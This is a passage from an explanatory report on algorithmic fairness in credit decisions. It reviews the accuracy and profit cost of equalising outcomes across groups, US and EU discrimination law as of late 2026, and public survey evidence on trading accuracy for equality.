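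This shows that group cutoffs lose the least accuracy of the known ways to equalise error rates on data of this kind. It doesn't show that they lose none, and the loss depends on how strict the requirement is. Exact equality can require the partly random decisions in Hardt and colleagues' method, but in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a difference of 5 points made them unnecessary. The gap in error rates also depends on how many groups the developer compares. On the income task, the most accurate model's error rates differed by up to 38 points across four racial groups, but by only 16 points between white and Black people.

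Newer benchmarks mostly support simple methods. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional fairness methods consistently did better on tabular data (records in rows and columns) than methods that steer a large language model through its prompt and the examples in it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat specialised fairness methods, both for images and for models that combine images with text. No method won on every dataset. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to improve accuracy, made models both fairer and more accurate on several datasets.

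A small change in overall accuracy can hide larger changes for each group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that fairness methods for tabular data usually raise the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions and lower the privileged group's. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate rose substantially in 38% to 84% of tasks, and the privileged group's fell substantially in 31% to 63%. The gains and losses can partly cancel out in the average.

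In *FADE*, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) combined existing and new models into a weighted average and found that they could sometimes minimise several measures of unfairness at once with little effect on accuracy. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because a model can reduce several measures of unfairness without bringing them all to zero. They also improved on both the fairness and the accuracy of COMPAS. Mishler and Kennedy stress that the shape of the trade-off depends on the data, the measures and the set of models.

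As of late 2026, the evidence on tabular data supports building the most accurate model possible and then adjusting its cutoffs, if the developer is allowed to use group membership. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for the loss in accuracy, which was close to zero in the four public programmes and several points in some of the other studies.

### Gains that come from chance

A developer who tests many models and keeps the fairest will sometimes keep one that was just lucky. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and a lender tests each on a separate sample of 500 applicants per group, approving about half. The smallest measured gap would be about 2 points by chance alone. The lender would think it had removed most of the gap, but the model would still have the full 10-point gap in use.

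On COMPAS, the models that Cruz and colleagues' search selected had an average fairness score of 97.0 on the data used to choose them but 41.6 on new data. They blame the drop on the small dataset and a strict limit on false positives. On the bank fraud data, which had about 500,000 records, the score did not fall. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their later benchmark because of problems with how its data were gathered. They also excluded the German credit records, which cover only 1,000 people from the 1970s.

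The lender can guard against luck by measuring the chosen model again on data not used to choose it. Rodolfa and colleagues did this by testing on a later period, so their finding is less likely to be due to luck than one from a single split of the data. Hays and colleagues measured every model on the full dataset from which they drew their samples, so the spread they report is also more than test noise. But a lender doesn't know its models' true disparities when it chooses, so it may not pick the fairest one.

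### Small losses in accuracy and large losses in money

A loss of one or two points in accuracy can matter, depending on what each mistake costs. When the lender with money for 90 loans equalised approvals, its precision fell by only 2.5 points, but its profit fell by a quarter, from 45 to 33.75. This is because it replaced 15 loans that each earned 0.5 with 15 that each lost 0.25.

In the bank fraud case, recall fell by 6.4 points, so the bank would miss another 64 of every 1,000 fraudulent applications. Whether that is too much depends on the size of the frauds and on how many honest customers the fairer model accepts who would otherwise have been rejected because of their age.

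The same problem affects model multiplicity. The quadrillion lending rules with an accuracy of 75.5% are equally good only if accuracy is the goal. Each loan to an applicant with a 0.5 chance of repaying loses 1.5 on average, so profit ranges from 30 if the lender refuses all 50 of these applicants to −45 if it approves them all. A lender that wants to use multiplicity should therefore define its set of good models by profit. If the lender in the running example would accept a loss of 5% of its maximum profit, or 2.25, it could approve nine more people in group B with a 0.75 chance of repaying. The gap in approval rates would fall from 30 points to 21, which is a real improvement for a small loss of profit but still far from equality.

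### When group-specific cutoffs are not allowed

The most encouraging results depend on group-specific cutoffs. Organisations that don't know people's groups, or aren't allowed to use them, have to rely on methods such as choosing among models, which Lamba and colleagues found reduced accuracy or failed to improve fairness.

Retraining might work better because the lender can look for a model with a smaller gap and still apply one cutoff to everyone. The models in Hays and colleagues' study varied enough to make this worth trying, but the study doesn't show that a large lender would find as much variation. In the running example, reducing the gap from 30 points to 10 reduces profit by 5 with separate cutoffs and by 15 with a common one.

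## What discrimination law requires when a fairer model costs something

The law may stop a lender from keeping a gap between groups that maximises its profit, and it may also stop it from closing that gap in the cheapest way. In US law, the first limit comes from the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers rules that ignore a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, but still put one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The second comes from the doctrine of disparate treatment, which covers treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

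The two most important federal statutes for lending are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers housing, including mortgages. For decades, regulators held that both prohibit disparate impact. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under ECOA, decided that ECOA does not, and opponents are challenging that decision in court. The disparate impact test still matters for mortgages, and it is the closest thing in US law to a rule on how much a lender must give up for a fairer model.

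### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about an employer that required a high school diploma and an aptitude test. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, describe how courts and regulators carried it over to credit:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
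2. The lender shows that the practice makes its credit assessments more predictive or meets another legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

The federal housing department, HUD (2013), wrote a burden-shifting test of this kind into its rules under the Fair Housing Act.

At the first step, plaintiffs usually rely on the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by the other's. The lender in the running example approves 30% of group B and 60% of group A, so its ratio is 0.5. But if the plaintiff has to compare applicants with the same score, the disparity disappears, because the lender treats everyone who scores 0.9 alike and everyone who scores 0.75 alike. Caro and colleagues report arguments for both methods. Controlling for credit history accounts for real differences between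 the groups, but it can hide the effect of the challenged policy.

Plaintiffs also need data. In a 1980 case against the oil company Amoco, which used ZIP codes to judge credit applications, the plaintiff couldn't show that the practice had led the company to reject more Black applicants. Since 1989, Congress has required mortgage lenders to collect and disclose applicants' race, which makes the first step easier.

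Practices that have nothing to do with risk fail at the second step. Ally Financial, for example, set an interest rate based on a borrower's risk, then let car dealers add a markup. In 2013 the CFPB found that Black borrowers paid markups averaging 0.29 percentage points more than those paid by similar white borrowers, and that no legitimate business need justified the policy. A lender can much more easily defend a cutoff set at its break-even point.

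### How much lost performance still meets the need

Before the 2026 change, the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, allowed a practice with a disparate impact only if it served a legitimate purpose that could not "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less discriminatory way. "As well" suggests that the alternative must match the original's performance, while "reasonably" leaves some room. Caro and colleagues interpret the standard as requiring performance at or close to the original level. Courts have had few chances to say how close, because ECOA cases have rarely reached the third step.

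If the alternative model has to match the performance of the lender's model, fairness only breaks ties between models that serve the lender's purpose equally well, and the lender gives up nothing. If the alternative can perform slightly worse, the law limits the loss in performance and requires the smallest gap between groups within that limit. This reverses the usual fairness constraint, which limits the gap and maximises performance.

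The running example shows how much depends on the size of the permitted loss. The lender could narrow the gap with one rule for everyone by holding a lottery among all 60 applicants at 0.75. If it approved nine, it would expect three from group A and six from group B. The gap would shrink by 3 points, and profit would fall by 2.25, or 5%. The last column of the table shows what the lender could achieve with a separate cutoff for each group.

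| Loss of profit that a court would accept | Smallest gap with one rule for everyone | Smallest gap with separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | 30 points |
| 5% | 27 points | 21 points |
| 10% | 24 points | 12 points |
| One third | 10 points | 0 points |

The result also depends on what counts as the lender's need. Lowering the common cutoff to 0.75 raises expected accuracy from 60.5% to 75.5% and narrows the gap to 10 points, but it costs the lender a third of its profit. If the need is to classify borrowers correctly, the lower cutoff is a less discriminatory alternative that performs better than the original, but if the need is profit, it probably doesn't qualify as an alternative. Caro and colleagues report that some people think a lender can appeal only to the borrower's likelihood of repaying, but federal policy has accepted some appeals to profitability, provided that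 the need is "manifest" and not speculative. A lender whose records show that a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns could probably meet that condition.

The plaintiff traditionally has to find the alternative, but rarely has access to the lender's data or models. By 2023, CFPB officials were suggesting that lenders had to search for alternatives themselves. That would make the third step much more demanding, given the evidence that retraining a model tens of times can produce a fairer version with little loss of accuracy.

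### The ban on different treatment

The ban on disparate treatment rules out the last column of the table for most protected characteristics, because a separate cutoff by race or sex would make race or sex part of the decision. Under the commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected characteristic that a statistical credit score may use, and it can't count against older applicants.

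In the running example, this triples the cost of closing the first 20 points of the gap, and the last 10 are even more expensive. The cheapest way to close the last 10 with one rule for everyone is to approve everyone at 0.75 and reject a third of the applicants at 0.9. This would approve 60% of each group and reduce profit to 15. Separate cutoffs also approve 60% of each group, but they yield a profit of 37.5 and reject no one at 0.9.

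The ban on disparate treatment is therefore a strict constraint, since no gain in profit or fairness justifies an exception. It limits how a lender may make decisions, but not how large the gap may be. It also changes which models are dominated. The common cutoff at 0.75 no longer is, because no other rule that ignores group membership beats it on both profit and the gap.

The two doctrines are in tension, because a lender can't look for a less discriminatory alternative without checking how each model affects each group. The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to change their policies because of racial outcomes, and that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee may forbid this. Opponents answer that the Supreme Court has upheld disparate-impact claims under several statutes, and that lenders can comply without preferring anyone by race. Much depends on whether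 choosing a model partly for its racial results counts as treating applicants differently. An applicant who loses a loan because the lender chose the fairer model has still faced the same rule as everyone else, unlike an applicant who faces a higher cutoff because of race.

Lenders used to have one clear exception, the special purpose credit programme, in which they could make a protected characteristic a condition of eligibility to reach people who would otherwise probably not get credit or would get it on worse terms. With a written plan and evidence of need, the lender in the example might have used such a programme to make its 30 extra loans in group B. The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. They may still use other characteristics, such as religion or marital status, but only with evidence that each borrower would have been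 refused credit because of that characteristic.

### US lending rules in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Caro and colleagues note that the order told agencies to give such cases low priority under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB then proposed to remove the disparate-impact test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and issued the proposed rule unchanged on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21.

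The CFPB bases its decision on the wording of the statute. The Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court treated those words as evidence that Congress cared about effects as well as motives. ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate". Opponents point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending also lacks such wording, yet the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to it. The CFPB replies that this section exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no similar exemption.

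Opponents' best evidence is a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers the report too weak to override the statute's text. The agency may well be right about how the current Supreme Court would read the statute, but its argument has no bearing on whether the old test was good policy.

The CFPB's policy concern is that the risk of liability deters lenders from trying new methods, including AI models that could extend credit to more people. Many opponents see AI as a reason to keep the test, because it is hard to prove that anyone intended a complex model to discriminate. Under the new commentary, a neutral input is unlawful only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. The lender in the running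 example has no such intention, so under this reading of ECOA it can keep its 30-point gap even if an equally profitable model would close it.

Two lawsuits could change this. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, the parties will be filing arguments until January 12, 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second case in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

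The plaintiffs in the first case include two firms that sell fair-lending analysis or software and expect to lose business. The CFPB can't change the Fair Housing Act, so National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* overstates the rule's effect on mortgage lenders when it says banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. Federal agencies may bring few cases under that act, but private plaintiffs can still sue. A lender that makes both mortgages and car loans may therefore have to justify a disparity in its mortgage lending but not in its car lending. Opponents of the rule object to this split in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026).

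State laws on disparate impact also still apply. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one of their inputs, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The allegations rested partly on state consumer protection law, and the CFPB's rule does not undo the settlement. The CFPB acknowledges it has no authority over state disparate impact laws.

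Lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race from other data to test their models. The CFPB declined to put this in the rule, saying the guidance would have to be too detailed and that it couldn't advise on other laws. A lender that must avoid disparate impact under state law therefore has no federal assurance that it may use the usual method of measuring that impact.

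### The EU's rules on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build and document AI systems. It classes most of those that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 10, the provider of such a system must examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The system must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, and in some cases the provider must tell its customers how well it performs for particular groups.

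This comes closer than the US rules to treating fairness as a separate objective, because the provider has to examine bias even if nobody has complained. But the Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or say how much accuracy to give up to reduce bias, and it doesn't require a provider to show the alternatives it rejected. A bank could therefore comply without finding out how much accuracy or profit it would lose by narrowing the gap.

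The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

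The amendments also make bias easier to measure. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some processing of this kind. This gives European lenders clearer permission to measure disparities, while American lenders are still waiting for the courts.

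Older EU equality law already applies to lenders, whether or not they use AI. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. It is hard to call a model necessary if a fairer one works equally well. If the fairer one works slightly worse, a European court has to decide whether the lender must accept that loss, as an American court does at the third step of the disparate-impact test.

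### A regulator who can inspect the model

Rambachan and colleagues ask what rules a regulator should set when only some firms are prejudiced. In their model, the regulator wants the same decisions as an unprejudiced firm, but doesn't know which firms are prejudiced or which facts about applicants predict the outcome. It can only tell firms what information they may use, not how many people to accept from each group.

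Suppose human loan officers make the decisions and ask for applicants' postcodes. Postcodes may help honest lenders predict repayment, but a prejudiced lender could use them to turn away people from areas where most residents belong to group B. If the regulator bans postcodes, honest lenders make worse decisions, but if it allows them, prejudiced lenders can hide their discrimination. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility trade-off. They find that the best rules then resemble existing law, with a ban on disparate treatment and tests for disparate impact, and that some discrimination always remains.

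Algorithms can make concealed prejudice detectable, but only if firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then check whether postcodes predict repayment and whether the lender gives the same decision to everyone with the same predicted risk. The regulator should let firms use any predictive input, because honest lenders gain accuracy and prejudiced ones can no longer use the input to conceal their prejudice. If the same facts predict the same outcomes across firms, the regulator can make prejudiced firms decide exactly as unprejudiced ones do, which reduces discrimination to zero.

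This is a stronger argument for inspecting models than for lifting bans on inputs. A lender that discloses its inputs but keeps its training data secret doesn't meet the condition, and US law doesn't require it to disclose that data. The AI Act comes closer to meeting it, because it entitles the authorities to the documentation and data sets behind high-risk systems.

The model is also of little use for analyzing the use of race itself. It assumes that the groups have the same average outcomes once the other facts about applicants are known, so adding race wouldn't improve the predictions. That assumption doesn't fit the college admissions data, where including race did improve the predictions.

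The model also doesn't help a regulator decide how much profit a lender should give up. Only prejudice counts as a problem in the model, so the lender in the running example would pass the inspection. Its scores are accurate, it applies one cutoff to everyone, and an honest lender would produce the same 30-point gap. A regulator that objects to the gap itself has a goal that Rambachan and colleagues leave out of this part of their analysis.

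### Counting how well a model predicts for each group

In practice, US courts and regulators have compared groups' approval rates, interest rates and fees. Caro and colleagues want them also to check for what they call differential validity, a difference between groups in how closely a lender's decisions match who would actually repay.

Their example is a lender that uses an excellent score for one group and flips a coin for the other, an extreme version of Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity. If the lender in the running example approved 60 people in group B by lottery, the adverse impact ratio would be 1, so a plaintiff would fail at the first step. But about 17 of those 60 borrowers would default, compared with 10 or 11 if the lender chose the best applicants, and profit would be 6 instead of 37.5.

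Credit records tend to be shorter and less informative for minority applicants, so these applicants' credit scores contain more noise. Some get a score that is too low and lose a loan they would have repaid, while others get one that is too high and take on a debt they can't repay. Lenders have little incentive to fix this, because turning away a good borrower mostly harms the borrower.

To support their view, Caro and colleagues cite ECOA's stated purpose, which is to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers", and a 2020 letter in which the CFPB required the online lender Upstart to test its model's predictive accuracy by group. They also argue that lenders now avoid more predictive models for fear of widening the gap in approval rates. If validity counted too, a lender could defend a model that identifies more of the good borrowers in every group.

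They propose that the law weigh both disparities together. A court would then need some way to trade these two measures of fairness against each other and against the lender's business need. The CFPB's new rule is a further obstacle. On the CFPB's reading, ECOA doesn't prohibit neutral practices with unequal effects, and a model that unintentionally predicts badly for one group is such a practice.

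The weakest part of the proposal is its measure of validity. For simplicity, it uses the share of future repayers whom the lender approves, which is the same quantity that equal opportunity compares across groups. By that measure, the lender in the running example has a severe difference in validity, with 68% in group A and 37.5% in group B. But the scores rank applicants almost equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.73 in A and 0.71 in B. The 30 extra approvals in group B would remove the measured difference without improving any predictions. A regulator who relied on this measure might tell the lender to collect better data on group B, even though the cutoff is the main cause of the difference.

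## What members of the public choose between accurate and equal models

Discrimination law does not specify how much accuracy or profit a lender must give up for a fairer model. One way to decide is to ask the public, and researchers have surveyed thousands of people about this choice. In some surveys most people accept a slightly less accurate model that treats groups more equally, while in others about three quarters choose accuracy.

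### How a conjoint experiment works

Asking people whether fairness matters reveals little about what they would give up for it, because most will say yes. In a conjoint experiment, each person instead makes several choices between two options shown side by side. Each option has several features, which a computer sets at random.

Suppose people in a survey choose between pairs of lending models that differ in profit and in the gap in approval rates between groups. Profit and gap are assigned at random, so models with small gaps earn the same on average as models with large ones. If people pick the small-gap models more often, the gap must be the reason. Say they pick models with a 10-point gap 55% of the time and models with a 30-point gap 45% of the time. Each point of gap closed then adds 0.5 percentage points to a model's chance of being picked. Say they also pick models that earn 45 units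 of profit 60% of the time and models that earn 30 units 40% of the time. Each unit of profit then adds about 1.33 percentage points. Dividing 0.5 by 1.33 shows that these people would give up about 0.375 units of profit for each point of gap closed. The lender in the running example would lose only 0.25 units per point, so on average they would want it to close its gap.

Researchers call the effect of one feature, averaged over all the others, its average marginal component effect. This average can hide disagreement, because a feature with no average effect may be one that nobody cares about or one that half the participants like and half dislike.

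### How support falls as the loss grows

Mourali and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in August 2023 with 1,975 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants chose between two algorithms for a bank, an insurer or a healthcare provider. The "equal treatment" algorithm ignored group membership and was more accurate overall, but it made more mistakes about one group. The "equal impact" algorithm was less accurate but was designed to remove that disparity. Each person made 12 choices, 23,700 in total.

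Seven features varied, including which group was at a disadvantage, how serious a refusal would be, and which algorithm the organisation already used. Participants chose the equal-impact algorithm in 53.5% of cases. The two features that mattered most by far were how much accuracy the equal-impact algorithm lost and how much more likely the other algorithm was to misclassify members of the disadvantaged group.

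| Size of the loss or disadvantage | Chose equal impact, by accuracy lost | Chose equal impact, by disadvantage removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 47% |
| 10% | 56% | 53% |
| 20% | 39% | 61% |

Between the smallest and largest values, each point of lost accuracy reduced support by about 1.7 points, and each point of disadvantage raised support by about 0.9 points. Participants were therefore willing to give up about half a point of accuracy to remove one point of disadvantage.

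That figure is rough, partly because the survey's wording was ambiguous. For example, the statement that women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men" could mean a difference of 20 percentage points, or error rates of about 9% for men and 11% for women. Mourali and colleagues suspected that participants might not have understood what the percentages meant in practice, so they ran a second experiment with concrete numbers.

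This time, 594 people chose between two algorithms for approving loans. The equal-treatment algorithm classified 90 of every 100 applicants correctly. Some participants saw a version that wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, a gap of 20 points, and others saw a gap of 10 or 4 points. The equal-impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 qualified applicants of either sex, and its overall accuracy was 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 points lower than the equal-treatment algorithm's. The researchers dropped the 20-point accuracy loss from their main analysis because some participants saw a wrong-refusal rate mistyped as 917%.

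The predicted probability of choosing the equal-impact algorithm fell as it lost more accuracy, from 83% at a loss of 2 points to 68% at 5, 38% at 10 and 15% at 15. The probability rose with the size of the other algorithm's gap, from 29% at 4 points to 50% at 10 and 73% at 20. The next table combines the two sets of estimates.

| Accuracy lost | Gap of 4 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 20 points |
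|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 66% | 82% | 93% |
| 5 points | 47% | 67% | 85% |
| 10 points | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| 15 points | 7% | 14% | 31% |

By these estimates, a typical participant would give up about 4.5 points of accuracy to close a 4-point gap, 8 to close a 10-point gap and 12 to close a 20-point gap. The exchange rate falls from about 1.1 points of accuracy for each point of a small gap to 0.6 for each point of a large one. (The table assumes that the loss and the gap affect choices independently. A more complicated model fitted the data slightly better on one test, but the researchers preferred the simpler one.)

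The probabilities are for a typical participant, not the shares of people who chose each option. Because participants differed a great deal, the shares are closer to 50%. A standard approximation converts the 83%, 68%, 38% and 15% to shares of about 71%, 61%, 43% and 27%. Support still falls as the loss grows, but less steeply than in the published figures.

Before choosing, participants had to agree that higher accuracy means higher profits for the bank. This is false in the running example, where closing the gap raises the lender's accuracy but lowers its profit. The lender therefore can't learn from the experiment how much profit the public would want it to give up.

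Choices differed widely by party. In the first experiment, the predicted probability of choosing equal impact was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. In the second, it was 66%, 41% and 34%. Democrats favoured accuracy only when the loss reached 20 points. Mourali and colleagues write that conservatives preferred equal impact when the inequality was large enough, but the first experiment doesn't support this. On average, Republicans still favoured the accurate algorithm at the largest disadvantage, and even when the loss was only 5 points they were at most indifferent.

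### How much people value equality for its own sake

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, found much less concern about the gap itself. In 2022 they surveyed 9,030 US adults, about half of whom considered the release of defendants before trial and the rest bank loans. Each person compared ten pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic. The survey showed three figures for each:

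- the crime rate among released defendants, or the default rate on loans
- the false positive rate for white people, meaning the share of low-risk people whom the decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused a loan
- the false positive rate for minorities

The figures ranged from 10% to 50% in the crime scenario and from 0% to 10% in the loan scenario. The researchers then worked out how much each figure affected people's choices. They did the same for a fourth figure, the gap between the two false positive rates, which the survey did not display.

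| One-point increase in | Change in chance of being chosen, crime | Change in chance of being chosen, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 points | −4.3 points |
| False positive rate, minorities | −0.8 points | −3.6 points |
| False positive rate, white people | −0.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Gap between the two rates | −0.2 points | −0.8 points |

In the crime scenario, removing a 20-point gap raises a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by about 4 points. Cutting both false positive rates by 3 points has about the same effect. In the loan scenario, removing a 5-point gap raises that chance by less than cutting both rates by 1 point does.

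The last row measures only how much people dislike the difference itself, apart from any dislike of the errors that make it up, so it doesn't show that people hardly care about unequal treatment. Suppose a court's false positive rate is 40% for minority defendants and 20% for white defendants. The court could close the gap in three ways, and the weights in the table imply that people would react very differently to them.

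| How the court closes the gap | Minority rate | White rate | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors about minorities | 20% | 20% | +20 points |
| Both rates move to the middle | 30% | 30% | +6 points |
| More errors about white people | 40% | 40% | −8 points |

On average, respondents would welcome a change that protects minority defendants and reject one that makes the groups more equal only by making one worse off. They would even accept more errors about white defendants if errors about minority defendants fell by the same amount, partly because they gave more weight to errors about minorities. Democrats and nonwhite respondents did this most strongly, and Republicans did not do it at all. Otherwise, respondents ranked the four figures in much the same way across parties and races, and for human and algorithmic decision-makers.

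When Bansak and Paulson asked people directly about their priorities, people gave equality more weight than they had in their choices. In the crime scenario, 54% put a low crime rate first, 26% equal false positive rates and 20% low false positive rates. But when they chose between models, both false positive rates counted for more than the gap between them. People may support equality more in principle than in practice, or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers would approve of.

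### When most people choose accuracy

The strongest support for accuracy comes from Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. They surveyed 777 people in the US between April and August 2025 and randomly assigned each to a scenario about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. About half answered questions about fairness, and the rest about security.

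In the mortgage scenario, an AI system offered lower interest rates to brunettes even if they were high-risk. The developer could correct this, but the corrected system would charge some low-risk applicants too much. Participants imagined being clients of the bank and picked one of four options.

| Wording of the option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| "The AI strongly favors brunettes; otherwise, it provides the correct interest rates." | 43% |
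| "The AI moderately favors brunettes, and it provides slightly incorrect interest rates." | 32% |
| "The AI slightly favors brunettes, and it provides moderately incorrect interest rates." | 25%, together with the next option |
| "The AI does not favor brunettes, and it provides highly incorrect interest rates" | See above |

Bosri and colleagues count the first two options as favouring accuracy. By that count, 75% of people chose accuracy for mortgages, 80% for prison sentences, 78% for insurance and 68% for hiring. But the second option is a compromise, and between 31% and 35% of people chose it in each scenario. Between 37% and 45% wanted full accuracy, whatever the favouritism.

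The participants did care about favouritism when removing it meant giving up something other than accuracy. In another question about hiring, removing the favouritism made it easier for the employer to find out whether an applicant had a criminal record, and 76% chose the options that put fairness first.

An earlier survey also found that people lean towards accuracy when mistakes are serious. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, offered participants three algorithms:

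| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Intermediate | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Some participants chose between algorithms for predicting skin cancer or the severity of flu, and others between algorithms for setting prison sentences or bail. People gave more weight to accuracy for skin cancer than for flu, and more for prison sentences than for bail.

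But the equal algorithm is worse for women than either alternative, so someone who cared only about women would reject it too. The intermediate algorithm is the best for women, but by only one point, and it is seven points worse for men. The survey therefore shows that people are less willing to accept equality that makes everyone worse off when lives are at stake, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a loss for men that substantially helped women.

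### Choosing between kinds of equality

In the main part of their research, Srivastava and colleagues held accuracy constant and asked which definition of fairness best matched people's judgements. Participants saw two algorithms' predictions about the same ten people, along with what had happened, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program chose the next pair to distinguish as well as possible between four definitions, so 20 questions were enough.

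Demographic parity matched the answers of 80 of the 100 participants who considered crime and 73 of the 100 who considered skin cancer. It is the easiest definition to check by eye, because it ignores whether the predictions were right. The researchers tried to rule out ease of checking as the explanation by calculating each measure for another 20 people per scenario. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the 20 for crime, but only 9 for cancer, which is short of the majority they report. Of the main participants, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population.

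Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*. They showed each of 502 online workers two models for deciding bail, using figures partly based on COMPAS. Each model was equal across races on one measure and unequal on another. For example, one model was equally accurate for both races but wrongly denied bail to 45% of one race and 24% of the other. The second model wrongly denied bail to 35% of each race but was 79% accurate for one race and 53% accurate for the other.

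Just over half of participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, and fewer than a fifth preferred the reverse. Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to equal rates of bail, but only when the model with unequal false positive rates disadvantaged white defendants. In most of the other comparisons, neither option had a clear lead, and at least 24% of participants supported each.

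People also disagree about how large a gap to allow. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people each set the largest difference between groups that they would accept. The average was 9.28 percentage points, and no two people set the same limits across the three types of fairness in the study. A lender with a 10-point limit would be close to the average, but many of the participants would disagree with that limit.

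All of these studies offer people finished models to choose from, but the tool that Hsiao and colleagues built at the University of Pennsylvania lets users set the risk cutoffs themselves and watch the fairness measures change. The researchers want to learn which points on the Pareto frontier people consider fair, and whether the framing of a survey question changes what they see as fair. So far they have described the project but not reported results.

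### Why the answers differ

The accuracy losses described in the surveys differed greatly in size. In the second experiment by Mourali and colleagues, support for equal impact fell below half at a loss of between 5 and 10 points. Bosri and colleagues gave no numbers, but a reader could easily take "highly incorrect" to mean a loss of well over 10 points. Most participants in the experiment by Mourali and colleagues would have rejected such a loss too, so the two sets of results may not conflict. In the four public programmes where adjusted cutoffs equalised recall, precision changed by less than a point. If that is typical, many organisations would face smaller losses than those at which the public turns against equality.

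A second difference is how directly the studies presented the gap. Mourali and colleagues stated it in words and named the disadvantaged group. Bansak and Paulson's survey explained in its introduction that unequal rates raise concerns about discrimination, but people had to subtract one rate from the other to find the gap. If some people didn't do this, the survey would understate how much they care. To check, the researchers compared people who took longer over the survey with those who rushed, and graduates with non-graduates. The gap mattered equally little to all of them, which counts against inattention as the main explanation. A better test would show the gap directly to a random half of participants.

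The wording used to describe the bias probably also affected people's choices. Bosri and colleagues chose the word "favors" because harsher words might have pushed people towards the answer that sounded most virtuous. One participant wrote that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group". But a bank that gives brunettes cheaper loans than equally risky clients with other hair colours charges everyone else more. The researchers acknowledge that favouritism and exclusion can amount to the same thing, and they warn that companies could use such wording to make bias more acceptable. Hair colour also has no history of discrimination comparable to that of race or sex, which may have made the favouritism seem less serious.

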